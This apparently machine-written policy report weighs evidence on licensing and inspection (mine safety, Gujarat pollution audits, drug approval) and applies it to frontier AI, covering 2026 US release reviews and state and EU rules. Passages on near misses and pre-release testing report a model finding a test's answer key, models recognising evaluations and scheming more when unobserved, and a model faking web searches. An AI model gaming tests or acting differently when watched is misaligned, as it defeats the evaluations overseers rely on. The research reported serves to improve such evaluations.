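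The other study followed infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, in English hospitals. Infections were already falling when an inspection program began, and they didn't fall faster afterwards. At 24 months the estimate was 70 more cases a quarter than expected, with a confidence interval from about 250 fewer to 390 more. So the review isn't evidence that hospital inspection works or that it fails.

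### Fines, inspections and the cost of safer mines

If an inspector finds a violation with probability p and the fine is F, a company that cares only about money will compare its expected fine, p × F, with the cost of obeying the rule. In this simple model, raising fines by 40% deters as much as raising the chance of detection by 40%, and costs the government far less.

American mines don't seem to have behaved this way. The federal mine safety agency raised its fines in April 2007, and that October it promised to carry out every inspection the law required, four a year at each underground mine and two at each surface mine. *Regulation Enforcement* (Gmeiner and Gmeiner, 2022) found no improvement in safety after the fines went up. After the inspections increased, accidents fell by about 40% at surface mines and 20% at underground mines. They fell only where the local office had increased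 its inspections by more than the median, which suggests that the cause wasn't mines everywhere becoming more careful after a disaster at a Utah mine that August.

The higher fines were in force for only about six months before inspections increased too, which is a short time to test their effect. The extra inspections also came when fines were already higher, so they might have achieved less with the old fines. Gmeiner and Gmeiner suggest that mine operators may treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule, or that the fines were still too small. A citation also sets a deadline for removing the hazard, and more than half of the deadlines were within a day, so more inspections lead to more repairs regardless of the size of the fine.

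An earlier study was much less favorable. In *Data Mining Mining Data*, Kniesner and Leeth tried more than 200 versions of their analysis of underground coal mines and mostly found that enforcement had no significant effect on safety. Even using the version most favorable to the agency, they calculated that miners would gain almost 700,000 years of life if a quarter of the enforcement budget went to measures such as heart disease screening. Because inspectors already visited every underground coal mine at least once a quarter, the study is better evidence about the value of additional enforcement than about what would happen with none.

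Safety can also cost more than it is worth. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) examined how other mines in the same state changed after a mining disaster, when a further accident would presumably bring heavier consequences. In the second year after a disaster, accident rates fell by 18% to 80%, depending on the type of accident or measure used, and productivity fell by 11%. There was some evidence that mines employed more managers.

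Using standard estimates of what people will pay to avoid injury and death, Gowrisankaran and colleagues calculated that mines gave up $2.51 of coal for every $1 of added safety. Mines may overreact after a disaster in ways that no inspector asked for, so this doesn't mean that ordinary inspections cost too much. And if the extra care made another disaster less likely, two years of accident records would hardly show it. Still, a fall in accidents is not enough to justify a rule, because the added safety can cost more than it is worth.

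### Who should pay the inspector?

Governments often rely on private auditors because they don't have enough inspectors. Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an annual audit since 1996. The rules for auditors were strict. Audit teams needed members with degrees in specified subjects and had to renew their certificates every two years. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for filing a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

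*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this arrangement had largely corrupted the audits. For the study, independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

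The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool.
- Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more.

Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Audit firms that worked for plants in both groups reported more honestly under the new terms. These firms had passed the same entry test, so the improvement came from how they were chosen, paid and checked.

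About six months after the last audits, plants in the treatment group polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants in the comparison group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a 28% reduction. The fall was mostly in water pollution. Capping the readings of a few very dirty plants in the comparison group cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

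The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and generally stayed above the limit. Honest audits gave plants a reason to avoid the readings that led to serious punishment, but little reason to cut pollution further, because the regulator rarely punished small violations severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% when they found pollution above 10 times the limit.

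The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered on its own. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, a higher fee achieves little if the plant can still replace an auditor who reports high pollution.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, with the plants paying a fixed fee. The regulated company can therefore pay for its audit, so long as it can't choose the auditor or set the price. Random assignment needs enough competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and a new industry such as AI may have far fewer.

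### What does a license add to inspection?

None of these studies directly compares inspection with an entry test. The closest is Currie and Hotz's day care study, in which education requirements for the person in charge seemed to prevent injuries and more frequent inspections did not. The evidence for inspection is still better overall, because it includes randomized trials. It also shows that inspection can improve safety where no license exists, so the case for adding a license has to rest on what inspectors can't do without one.

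A license requires companies to identify themselves to the regulator, which otherwise has to find them. When the Gujarat experiment began, the regulator had no definitive list of the plants that needed an audit, and around 30% of the plants in the study didn't file an audit in a given year. OSHA had to survey between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces annually to decide where to send its inspectors. Registration would give the regulator the same list of companies, however, and would delay them less.

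Licensing can also give a regulator information before any harm occurs. OSHA can use injury records to choose which workplaces to inspect because workplace injuries are common. A nuclear regulator can't wait for a record of meltdowns, so it has to ask the owner for evidence about the design before the reactor runs. This advantage is greatest when the first failure could be catastrophic, but it depends on whether the regulator can tell from that evidence if the design is safe.

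Third, licensing adds the threat of withdrawing permission. A government can sometimes close a dangerous operation that has no license, but a license can let it act because the holder has broken a condition, without first proving that an accident is likely. Losing its license would hurt a profitable company much more than most fines would.

### Is the threat believable?

A threat deters only if the company expects the regulator to carry it out. Suppose that breaking a rule saves a company $30 million, that inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing, and that losing the license would cost the company $1 billion. If the regulator withdraws the license in 10% of the cases it discovers, the expected loss is

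0.5 × 0.1 × $1 billion = $50 million,

and the company is better off obeying. If the regulator does so in only 2% of cases, the expected loss is $10 million and breaking the rule pays.

Withdrawing a large company's license also hurts its customers, workers and suppliers. The regulator may therefore prefer to forgive a violation once it has happened, and a company that expects this has less reason to obey. Tennessee's medical board faced this problem on a small scale when it worried about leaving an area without a doctor. Gujarat's regulator cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants in the study in a single year, but these were small and medium-sized plants, each with less than about $2 million invested, so they are weak evidence about a company whose closure would disrupt a whole economy. If such a company expects to lose its license only for an extreme violation, it may behave like the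 plants in Gujarat and avoid only extreme violations.

Threats of smaller penalties are more credible. If a mine operator misses the deadline for fixing a hazard, the inspector can order the operator to stop using the equipment or the affected part of the mine while the rest keeps working. This gives the agency an option between a fine that the operator can ignore and closing the whole mine.

A regulator can also refuse a company's next project while leaving its existing business alone. Nobody yet depends on a reactor that hasn't opened or an AI model that hasn't been released, so a refusal disrupts fewer people than a shutdown. This works only if the company needs permission for each new project, and it does nothing about dangers in what the company already runs. It also works better before the company has invested heavily, because once it has spent $10 billion on a plant, the regulator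 will be under heavy pressure to let it open.

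## How far does this evidence carry over to frontier AI?

No study has measured whether licensing frontier developers makes AI safer, so the evidence has to come from other fields. Its value depends on how closely those fields resemble AI. The table compares frontier AI with midwifery and nuclear power on five points.

| | Midwives, 1900–1940 | Nuclear reactors | Frontier AI | Effect on the case for a license |
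|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm | Patients | Workers and neighbors | Often people who never used the model | Strengthens it |
| Severity and frequency | Deaths, common | Catastrophe, very rare | Everyday harms, possible catastrophe | Strengthens it, but makes results hard to check |
| Number of license holders | Many individuals | Dozens of companies | Perhaps a dozen developers | Mostly strengthens it |
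| Speed of change | Slow | Slow | New models every few months | Weakens it |
| Known ways to prevent harm | Yes, such as clean hands | Mostly | Few with proven effects | Weakens it |

### Five points of comparison

A compulsory license is easiest to justify when the harm falls on people other than the buyer and seller, and frontier AI fits this well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers risks that include help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, whose victims may never have used the model. But some victims will live abroad, and a national license doesn't bind foreign developers.

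A license can also target the wrong party. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students got chatbots to name possible pandemic pathogens and explain how to obtain them. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) found similar information on Wikipedia and suggested that checks on laboratories might do more good than restrictions on AI. The Wikipedia comparison is less convincing now. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The point about laboratories still holds, though a government could regulate both.

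An AI catastrophe could be so severe that countries have reason to act before one happens, instead of learning from repeated disasters. But it would be hard to measure whether licensing works, because such disasters would be rare. Mothers died often enough for researchers to see a change after the midwife laws, whereas an AI license might prevent a disaster, or fail to, without anyone being able to tell.

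Licensing is easier to enforce when there are few developers. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for frontier AI in 2025, so a regulator could know each of them well, while workplace inspectors reach fewer than 1% of the sites they oversee. A skeptical Hoover Institution paper instead describes frontier development as the work of "dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions", which no single country can constrain. The second count is larger mainly because it includes developers further behind the leaders. If dangerous abilities appear only in the most advanced models, a license could cover nearly every developer whose models have them, at least for a while.

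AI changes much faster than anything in the earlier studies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, drew on four OpenAI models that people used between August 2025 and March 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 10.1 months to review a standard drug application in 2018, and a review that long could take longer than a model stays in use. Testing also assumes that a developer finishes and freezes a model before releasing it. That assumption fails for a model that keeps learning from its users, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out.

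The most damaging difference is that early midwifery had practices worth requiring as a condition of a license, while frontier AI has few proven ones. Bengio and colleagues report that evidence on whether AI risk management works in practice "remains limited", partly because few developers report incidents. Protection against theft is a partial exception, since developers can use methods from ordinary computer security. For preventing misuse or loss of control, a regulator would mostly be requiring practices that seem sensible but have no record of success.

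### Why drug approval is hard to copy

Many proposals for AI licensing are modeled on the FDA. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what that would involve. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, also led the study of drug-review deadlines.

Approval regulation requires a company to test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. The testing and the veto reinforce each other. The regulator can dictate how companies run their tests because it needs the results to make a decision, and companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers. A drug company also earns most of its profit from its newest products, so it has reason to keep the regulator's trust for the next application. This incentive should carry over well to AI developers, who replace their models even faster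 than drug companies replace their drugs.

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make the system work for drugs. The regulator can tell what the product is and which firms make it, and it has methods for measuring the risks. It can also see whether a firm is developing a product and whether the firm has run its tests. The industry has a manageable number of firms. Doctors, insurers and other institutions help enforce the rules. For example, insurers generally pay for a drug only if it is listed and a recognized provider prescribes it.

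Frontier AI meets these conditions unevenly. A drug is the same molecule in every patient, so researchers can combine results from thousands of people. But after an AI model is released, other companies can retrain it, connect it to new tools or remove its safeguards, and each change may alter the risk. Evidence about one version may therefore not apply to another, and the regulator must decide which changes create a new product. The company that makes the riskiest change may also know too little about the original model to test the result properly.

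Unreleased AI models pose a further problem because thieves can copy them, whereas an abandoned drug generally goes unused. Carpenter and Ezell, like Anderljung and colleagues, therefore ask whether the approval process would have to begin before a large training run.

The harms from AI are also deeply uncertain. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, and they have decades of data on how often it occurs and what it leads to. AI regulators may be able to list a danger but have no basis for giving it a probability, or they may not think of it at all. The usual remedy is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn against overreacting, because testers can always imagine the end of the world,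 and a regulator that responded to every such scenario with the strictest available measure would never approve anything.

Even drug regulators struggle to make companies complete the studies they commit to. Companies made 85 commitments to run further studies of drugs approved in 2008 and had fulfilled only 26 five years later. Banks face much closer supervision, with more than 60,000 examiners across American government agencies as of 2022. Nothing similar existed for AI developers when Carpenter and Ezell wrote, and many developers were reluctant to share information about their models.

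Lastly, most drugs harm only the people who take them, but AI could cause harm far beyond its users, including from a country with lax rules. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement matters much more for AI than for medicines. They note that companies that rent out computing power may be able to help by detecting large training runs. This helps less as the cost of training a dangerous model falls.

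They think the greatest obstacles are enforcing the rules on testing and development, and the lack of the large samples and well-defined risks that drug approval depends on. But they say explicitly that these obstacles do not prove such a system impossible. In their view, a government could keep making permission depend on testing as a possible goal, and work towards it through incident reports, common testing methods and lighter rules that show what works. They concede that the main weakness of going slowly is that the first severe accident might be hard to recover from.

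### Would disclosure, registration or auditing be easier?

Guha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing four kinds of rule. For each, they ask whether the necessary technical methods exist and whether an agency could administer it.

Disclosure may take more effort than it appears to, because officials need expertise to verify what companies tell them. It may also require information that nobody can collect. Registration can help the government learn who is building what, but the criteria for registering may not match how risky a developer's work is, and developers may evade the requirement.

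Licensing has the same problems and also requires the agency to define a passing standard in advance. Crash tests imitate real car accidents, but a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate. The agency must also decide which updates require a new license, since an update may introduce a danger or fix one. Guha and colleagues doubt that the government could hire enough experts for this and worry that the largest companies would shape the rules.

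Their own evidence shows that licensing AI is feasible when its use is narrow. By August 2024, the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI. Even for these devices, the agency was still working out how to handle updates, and was exploring plans that would let a manufacturer make certain limited changes under the device's original approval.

AI audits have no agreed standards either. New York City required employers to audit hiring software for bias, then twice delayed enforcing the law because so many people asked what the audit had to measure. Financial auditing is a mature field, but the body that oversees audits of American public companies still expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected for 2022.

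Guha and colleagues recommend starting with incident reports, which require little staff, and with independent audits in which the company doesn't control the auditor's pay. This is sensible, but as they acknowledge, an audit works like a license if the government must review it before a model is released. Someone then has to decide which results are bad enough to stop the release, which is the hardest problem with licensing. Their objections to licensing are weaker against a license with narrow conditions, such as protecting a model from theft, than against one meant to certify that a model is safe for every use.

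### The arithmetic of rare disasters

Suppose that each unlicensed developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, or 1 per 100 firm-years, and that a license halves this to 0.5. That would be an enormous success, far larger than the effect of the midwife laws. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect, researchers would need roughly

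(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 + 0.005) / (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

firm-years in each group. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rates. Ten firms, with five in each group, would need about 940 years. In practice a national license would cover every domestic developer at once, leaving no comparison group except foreign firms or the years before the law.

A few years without a disaster would be very little evidence for or against licensing. Ten firms accumulate 50 firm-years in five years. The chance of seeing no disaster in that time is e^−0.5, or 61%, without the license and e^−0.25, or 78%, with it. Five years without a disaster therefore wouldn't prove that the license worked or, if there were no license, that none was needed.

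More frequent events are much easier to study. If each firm had ten minor incidents a year and a license halved that number, the same formula shows that a study would need fewer than five firm-years per group, so ten firms, five in each group, could show the effect in about a year. Real incidents come in clusters and firms differ, so the study would probably take longer than a year, though not centuries.

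### What can researchers measure instead?

Medicine has long used substitutes of this kind. The FDA now approves many drugs because they shrink tumors or lower blood sugar, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. Carpenter and Ezell note that experts still argue about this practice. A drug can improve the substitute without helping the patient, and doctors discover this only by counting deaths later. That check may not be available for AI disasters.

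Near misses are probably the most informative substitute. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic reported in March 2026. While taking a test of web research, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred which test it was, found the answer key and used it. Nobody was hurt, but the incident showed that a model can defeat a test with the same skills the test is meant to measure.

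AI companies would report most near misses themselves, so a new license could change what they report as well as how many near misses occur. Workplace injury data have the same problem. Near misses may also have different causes from catastrophes, which is equally a concern with incident reports from nuclear reactors.

Security breaches are more directly connected to harm, because a thief who copies a model can use it without the developer's safeguards. But the most skilled thieves may go unnoticed, so a company that reports no breaches may have excellent security or may be bad at detecting intruders. Hiring people to attempt a break-in is more informative, because the regulator knows how many attempts there were.

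A regulator can most easily check whether a company ran the tests it promised to run, but on its own this is the weakest evidence of safety. The South African hospitals that came to meet their inspectors' standards barely improved on separate measures of care. For AI, compliance is useful only to the extent that the tests predict what a model will do after release.

### Do tests predict behavior after release?

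OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a new way to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. Researchers take real conversations with an older model, remove its last reply and have the new model write a new one. They count how often the new model misbehaves in these replies, and after its release they compare that rate with the rate in real use.

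Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. They report that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7, about as many as guessing would get.

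Predicting the rate itself was harder. The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior for GPT-5.4. For 11 of the 20, the forecast was more accurate than assuming no change, but on average it was no better. It did better when rates changed a lot, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 such cases. The worst error was in predicting how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Differences between the simulation and the real product seem to explain most of the large errors, so better engineering may reduce those errors.

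The method is much less useful for rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including one. The main results also come from ordinary chat and exclude business customers and the coding product. They provide little evidence about determined attackers or about abilities that nobody has yet tried to use.

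Outsiders using public data predict a model's misbehavior less accurately than its developer can. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), by two of the OpenAI researchers, discusses whether governments and independent researchers could use public conversations instead of private ones. In the full study, forecasts from public data were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data, and they picked the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. A regulator would therefore have good reason to ask for the company's data.

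Models can also recognize tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled 99–100% of those from standard tests as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real use and about 5% of those from simulated conversations. The low rate for simulated conversations is one of the main advantages of using them.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organization, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation made it act covertly more often. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models controlling robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. But *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes overall, and in one episode a model suspected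 a test and still went ahead with the hazardous instruction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, although it examined this in depth in just one open model.

If a model does behave better under test than in real use, tests are better grounds for refusing permission than for granting it. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a model that schemes in 5% of test cases when the limit is 10%. If it schemes 20 percentage points more often in real use, its true rate is 25%, and it passes a test that it should fail. But a test that shows a model can do something dangerous remains valid, because the model has done it.

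### Do standards have to come before the license?

Critics can argue that a license means little without reliable tests. The regulator would have to approve any model with the right paperwork or refuse models on instinct, and the public might trust its approval anyway. Good standards can also take a long time to develop. American agencies began researching automated fingerprint matching in 1967, published a standard for fingerprint ridges in 1986, and didn't collect all ten prints at every visa office and airport until at least 2008. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, which summarizes work by Guha and colleagues, says that establishing the agency and standards for an AI license would take months or years.

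Supporters can reply that licensing is what produces standards, because companies have little reason to agree on a demanding test until someone can stop them from selling a product that fails it. The history of drug regulation partly supports this. Under a 1906 law, the US government could inspect and remove most drugs only after they were on sale. It began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof that they work in 1962. Testing methods improved along with the regulator's powers, and European regulators, who had been more lenient, later moved toward the American approach.

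But the veto came three decades after the first law, and many of the better methods came from statistics and cancer research outside the agency. Even *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for seriously considering approval regulation of frontier AI, lists groundwork that should come first. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", because a government may lock in rules that don't work if it acts early, or leave people unprotected if it waits for proof.

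The supporters' argument is most convincing for problems that recur. A license could require developers to forecast how often a new model would misbehave and then publish the actual rate, so each release would show which tests worked. Drug regulators learned in much the same way, from harms common enough to count. A license can't create that feedback for a disaster that has never happened, so any standard for preventing one will have to rely on reasoning about causes and on substitute measures that nobody has been able to check.

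## Which governments already control the release of frontier AI, and with what result?

Some governments have begun to control AI releases without waiting for reliable tests. In China, companies need a regulator's approval before they open most chatbots to the public. The US government has withdrawn or delayed some models, though no law requires developers to get permission for a release. California, New York and the European Union make developers disclose and manage risks, but let them release models without approval. These interventions have changed some release dates, but no study has measured whether they made AI safer.

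### The American review order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. On June 2, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of such models before release.

The order told agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and may choose those partners with officials. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which the order cannot be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

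An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review. Lawfare reports that the White House canceled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, and other technology leaders. The loudest objection was that a review would slow American developers in their race with China. Another was that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. Trump signed the version with the shorter review period 12 days later.

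Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily let a civilian office in the Commerce Department test their models before release, as the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out. The order gave the central role to security agencies instead.

It also may not cover a model that a company only uses internally, because the 30 days come before the company shares the model with trusted partners, which may never happen. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wants developers to disclose any system above the threshold, whatever its stage of development.

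### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to tell Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic disabled both for all customers, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which were foreign nationals. Commerce apparently acted because Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

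The department lifted the controls on June 30. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported the next day that Fable 5 was available again worldwide. It had been unavailable for 19 days.

The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government acted after Anthropic added safeguards. If so, the withdrawal probably improved safety. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it is unclear which changes or assurances persuaded officials. Without knowing what the flaw was or how Anthropic fixed it, outsiders can't tell whether the 19-day withdrawal prevented serious harm or a minor problem.

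On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company didn't want such arrangements to become the "long-term default". Twelve days after the limited release, on July 8, news came that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

That is much shorter than a standard drug review, and OpenAI seems to have had to prove much less than the senators and researchers who proposed AI licenses in 2023 expected of a developer. The intervention probably did OpenAI little harm, but losing Fable 5 overnight may have done more harm to customers who had built products on it.

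### Is this a license?

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The think tank is left-leaning and hostile to Trump, but Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, reached much the same conclusion in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). When Trump signed the order, Ball predicted that it would work as a compulsory approval system.

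The June 12 controls created a licensing requirement in the strict sense, though a narrow one. Anthropic needed a license to export the two models or give foreign nationals access to them, and the requirement took effect only after it had released them. No such rule applied to GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied with a request, two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

Conner thinks the threat made the request compulsory in practice. This is plausible, but a company that sells to the government has other reasons to agree, and nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. Both cases, which are the best evidence of a de facto license, date from June, before officials finished the voluntary review framework on about August 1.

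The system lacks most of what makes an ordinary license predictable. AI developers had much less guidance than a driver, who can look up what the test covers, learn why he failed and challenge the decision.

**Criteria.** The government has not published its standards. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026) noted in July that the procedures and definitions were still missing, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the same in September, after officials had finished the framework. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed as open questions which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

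The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text of the Trump administration's AI framework on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement that month. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the administration withheld all 30 records it found, 60 pages in total, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

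Governments have decent reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass, and a good hacking test might teach people to hack. But neither reason justifies hiding who has to take the tests. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests combining classified tests with a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers would know whether to expect a review.

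The 30-day limit is the part of the order most like a well-run license. But it applies only to the voluntary review, not to the Commerce Department's use of export controls, so a developer could complete the review and still have its model restricted the following week.

Transformer mainly criticizes the June 12 decision for following no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger. Other developers therefore couldn't learn from it. If the department had described the kind of safeguard that failed, without the details an attacker would need, every company could have checked its own models for the same weakness.

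**Appeal.** A company can go to court and would have a strong case. American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog says these rules fit a chatbot poorly. A user who could ask the model for dangerous information hasn't yet received any, and the Commerce Department has previously said that potential access doesn't count as a release. The department could have controlled the models themselves, but in May 2025 it rescinded the rule that would have added the right category to its list of controlled items. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory licensing system that no statute supported.

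This legal weakness made no difference in June, because Anthropic took the models down the same day and the dispute ended long before a court would normally have ruled. A right of appeal gives little protection to a company that would lose more from a month of litigation than from complying.

Courts matter more when a restriction lasts. The Defense Department had separately labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a federal judge ruled that the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism, not a response to a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The ruling shows why a developer might want a judge to be able to check the government's reasons, but it concerned a different decision and isn't evidence that the June controls were retaliation.

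Few of the critics oppose a government veto in principle. Conner grants that the June action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. Anthropic, quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The James Madison Institute is the exception, arguing that any such veto, however well meant, will become a political tool of later administrations. Conner says that under the present system, for example, officials could secretly approve one political party as a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the other.

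### Who gains from the framework?

The companies that take part know what the framework contains. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that officials largely left out open-source developers when they previewed the framework. A challenger planning its first frontier model has to guess what the government will want, while its largest rivals can design for the review from the start. This advantage comes from knowing the standard, whereas critics of licensing usually worry about the cost of meeting one. The government could remove the advantage by publishing the framework's seven pages, in full or redacted.

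Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies submit only closed models, whose parameters they keep private. The framework expressly places no restriction on open-weight models after their release. Officials may have wanted to avoid entrenching a few closed developers, but if a closed model is delayed or withdrawn, its customers can switch to an open one that nobody reviewed. Many of the best open models are Chinese. The government has considered other measures against Chinese models, including restrictions on American companies that host them.

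There are no data yet on how many customers switched in June. The delays lasted two or three weeks, so probably few switched permanently. Switching would matter more if reviews took longer or if customers came to expect sudden withdrawals.

### An accord without a veto

On September 29, Trump signed a separate agreement with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI). Each company promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. According to the text, it may later make sense to turn these steps into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

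The promises had no dates until the companies met Trump's AI task force on December 3. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the schedule. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a first board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

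The accord gives the government no power to refuse anything. Each company also hires its own auditor, the arrangement that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits. An AI company may still choose a demanding auditor to protect its reputation.

### Rules in California, New York, Europe and China

The table compares four sets of binding rules. Only the Chinese one works like a license.

| Rules | Who is covered | Main duties | Approval before release? | Main sanction |
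|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties for those with high revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents | No | Fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | No | Fines |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Notify the European Commission; test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report incidents | No | Fines, restriction or recall |
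| China's generative AI measures | Services for the Chinese public that could influence opinion | Pass a security assessment and file with the regulator | Yes, in practice | Refusal or removal |

California's law took effect in January 2026. A large developer writes its own safety framework but must then follow it, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable without requiring officials to decide what counts as safe, but a company can avoid violations by promising little.

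The European rules go further, because they require a developer to assess and reduce serious risks whatever its own policy says. A developer can release a model without waiting for the European Commission's approval, but the Commission can later order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026, so there has been little time for effects to show.

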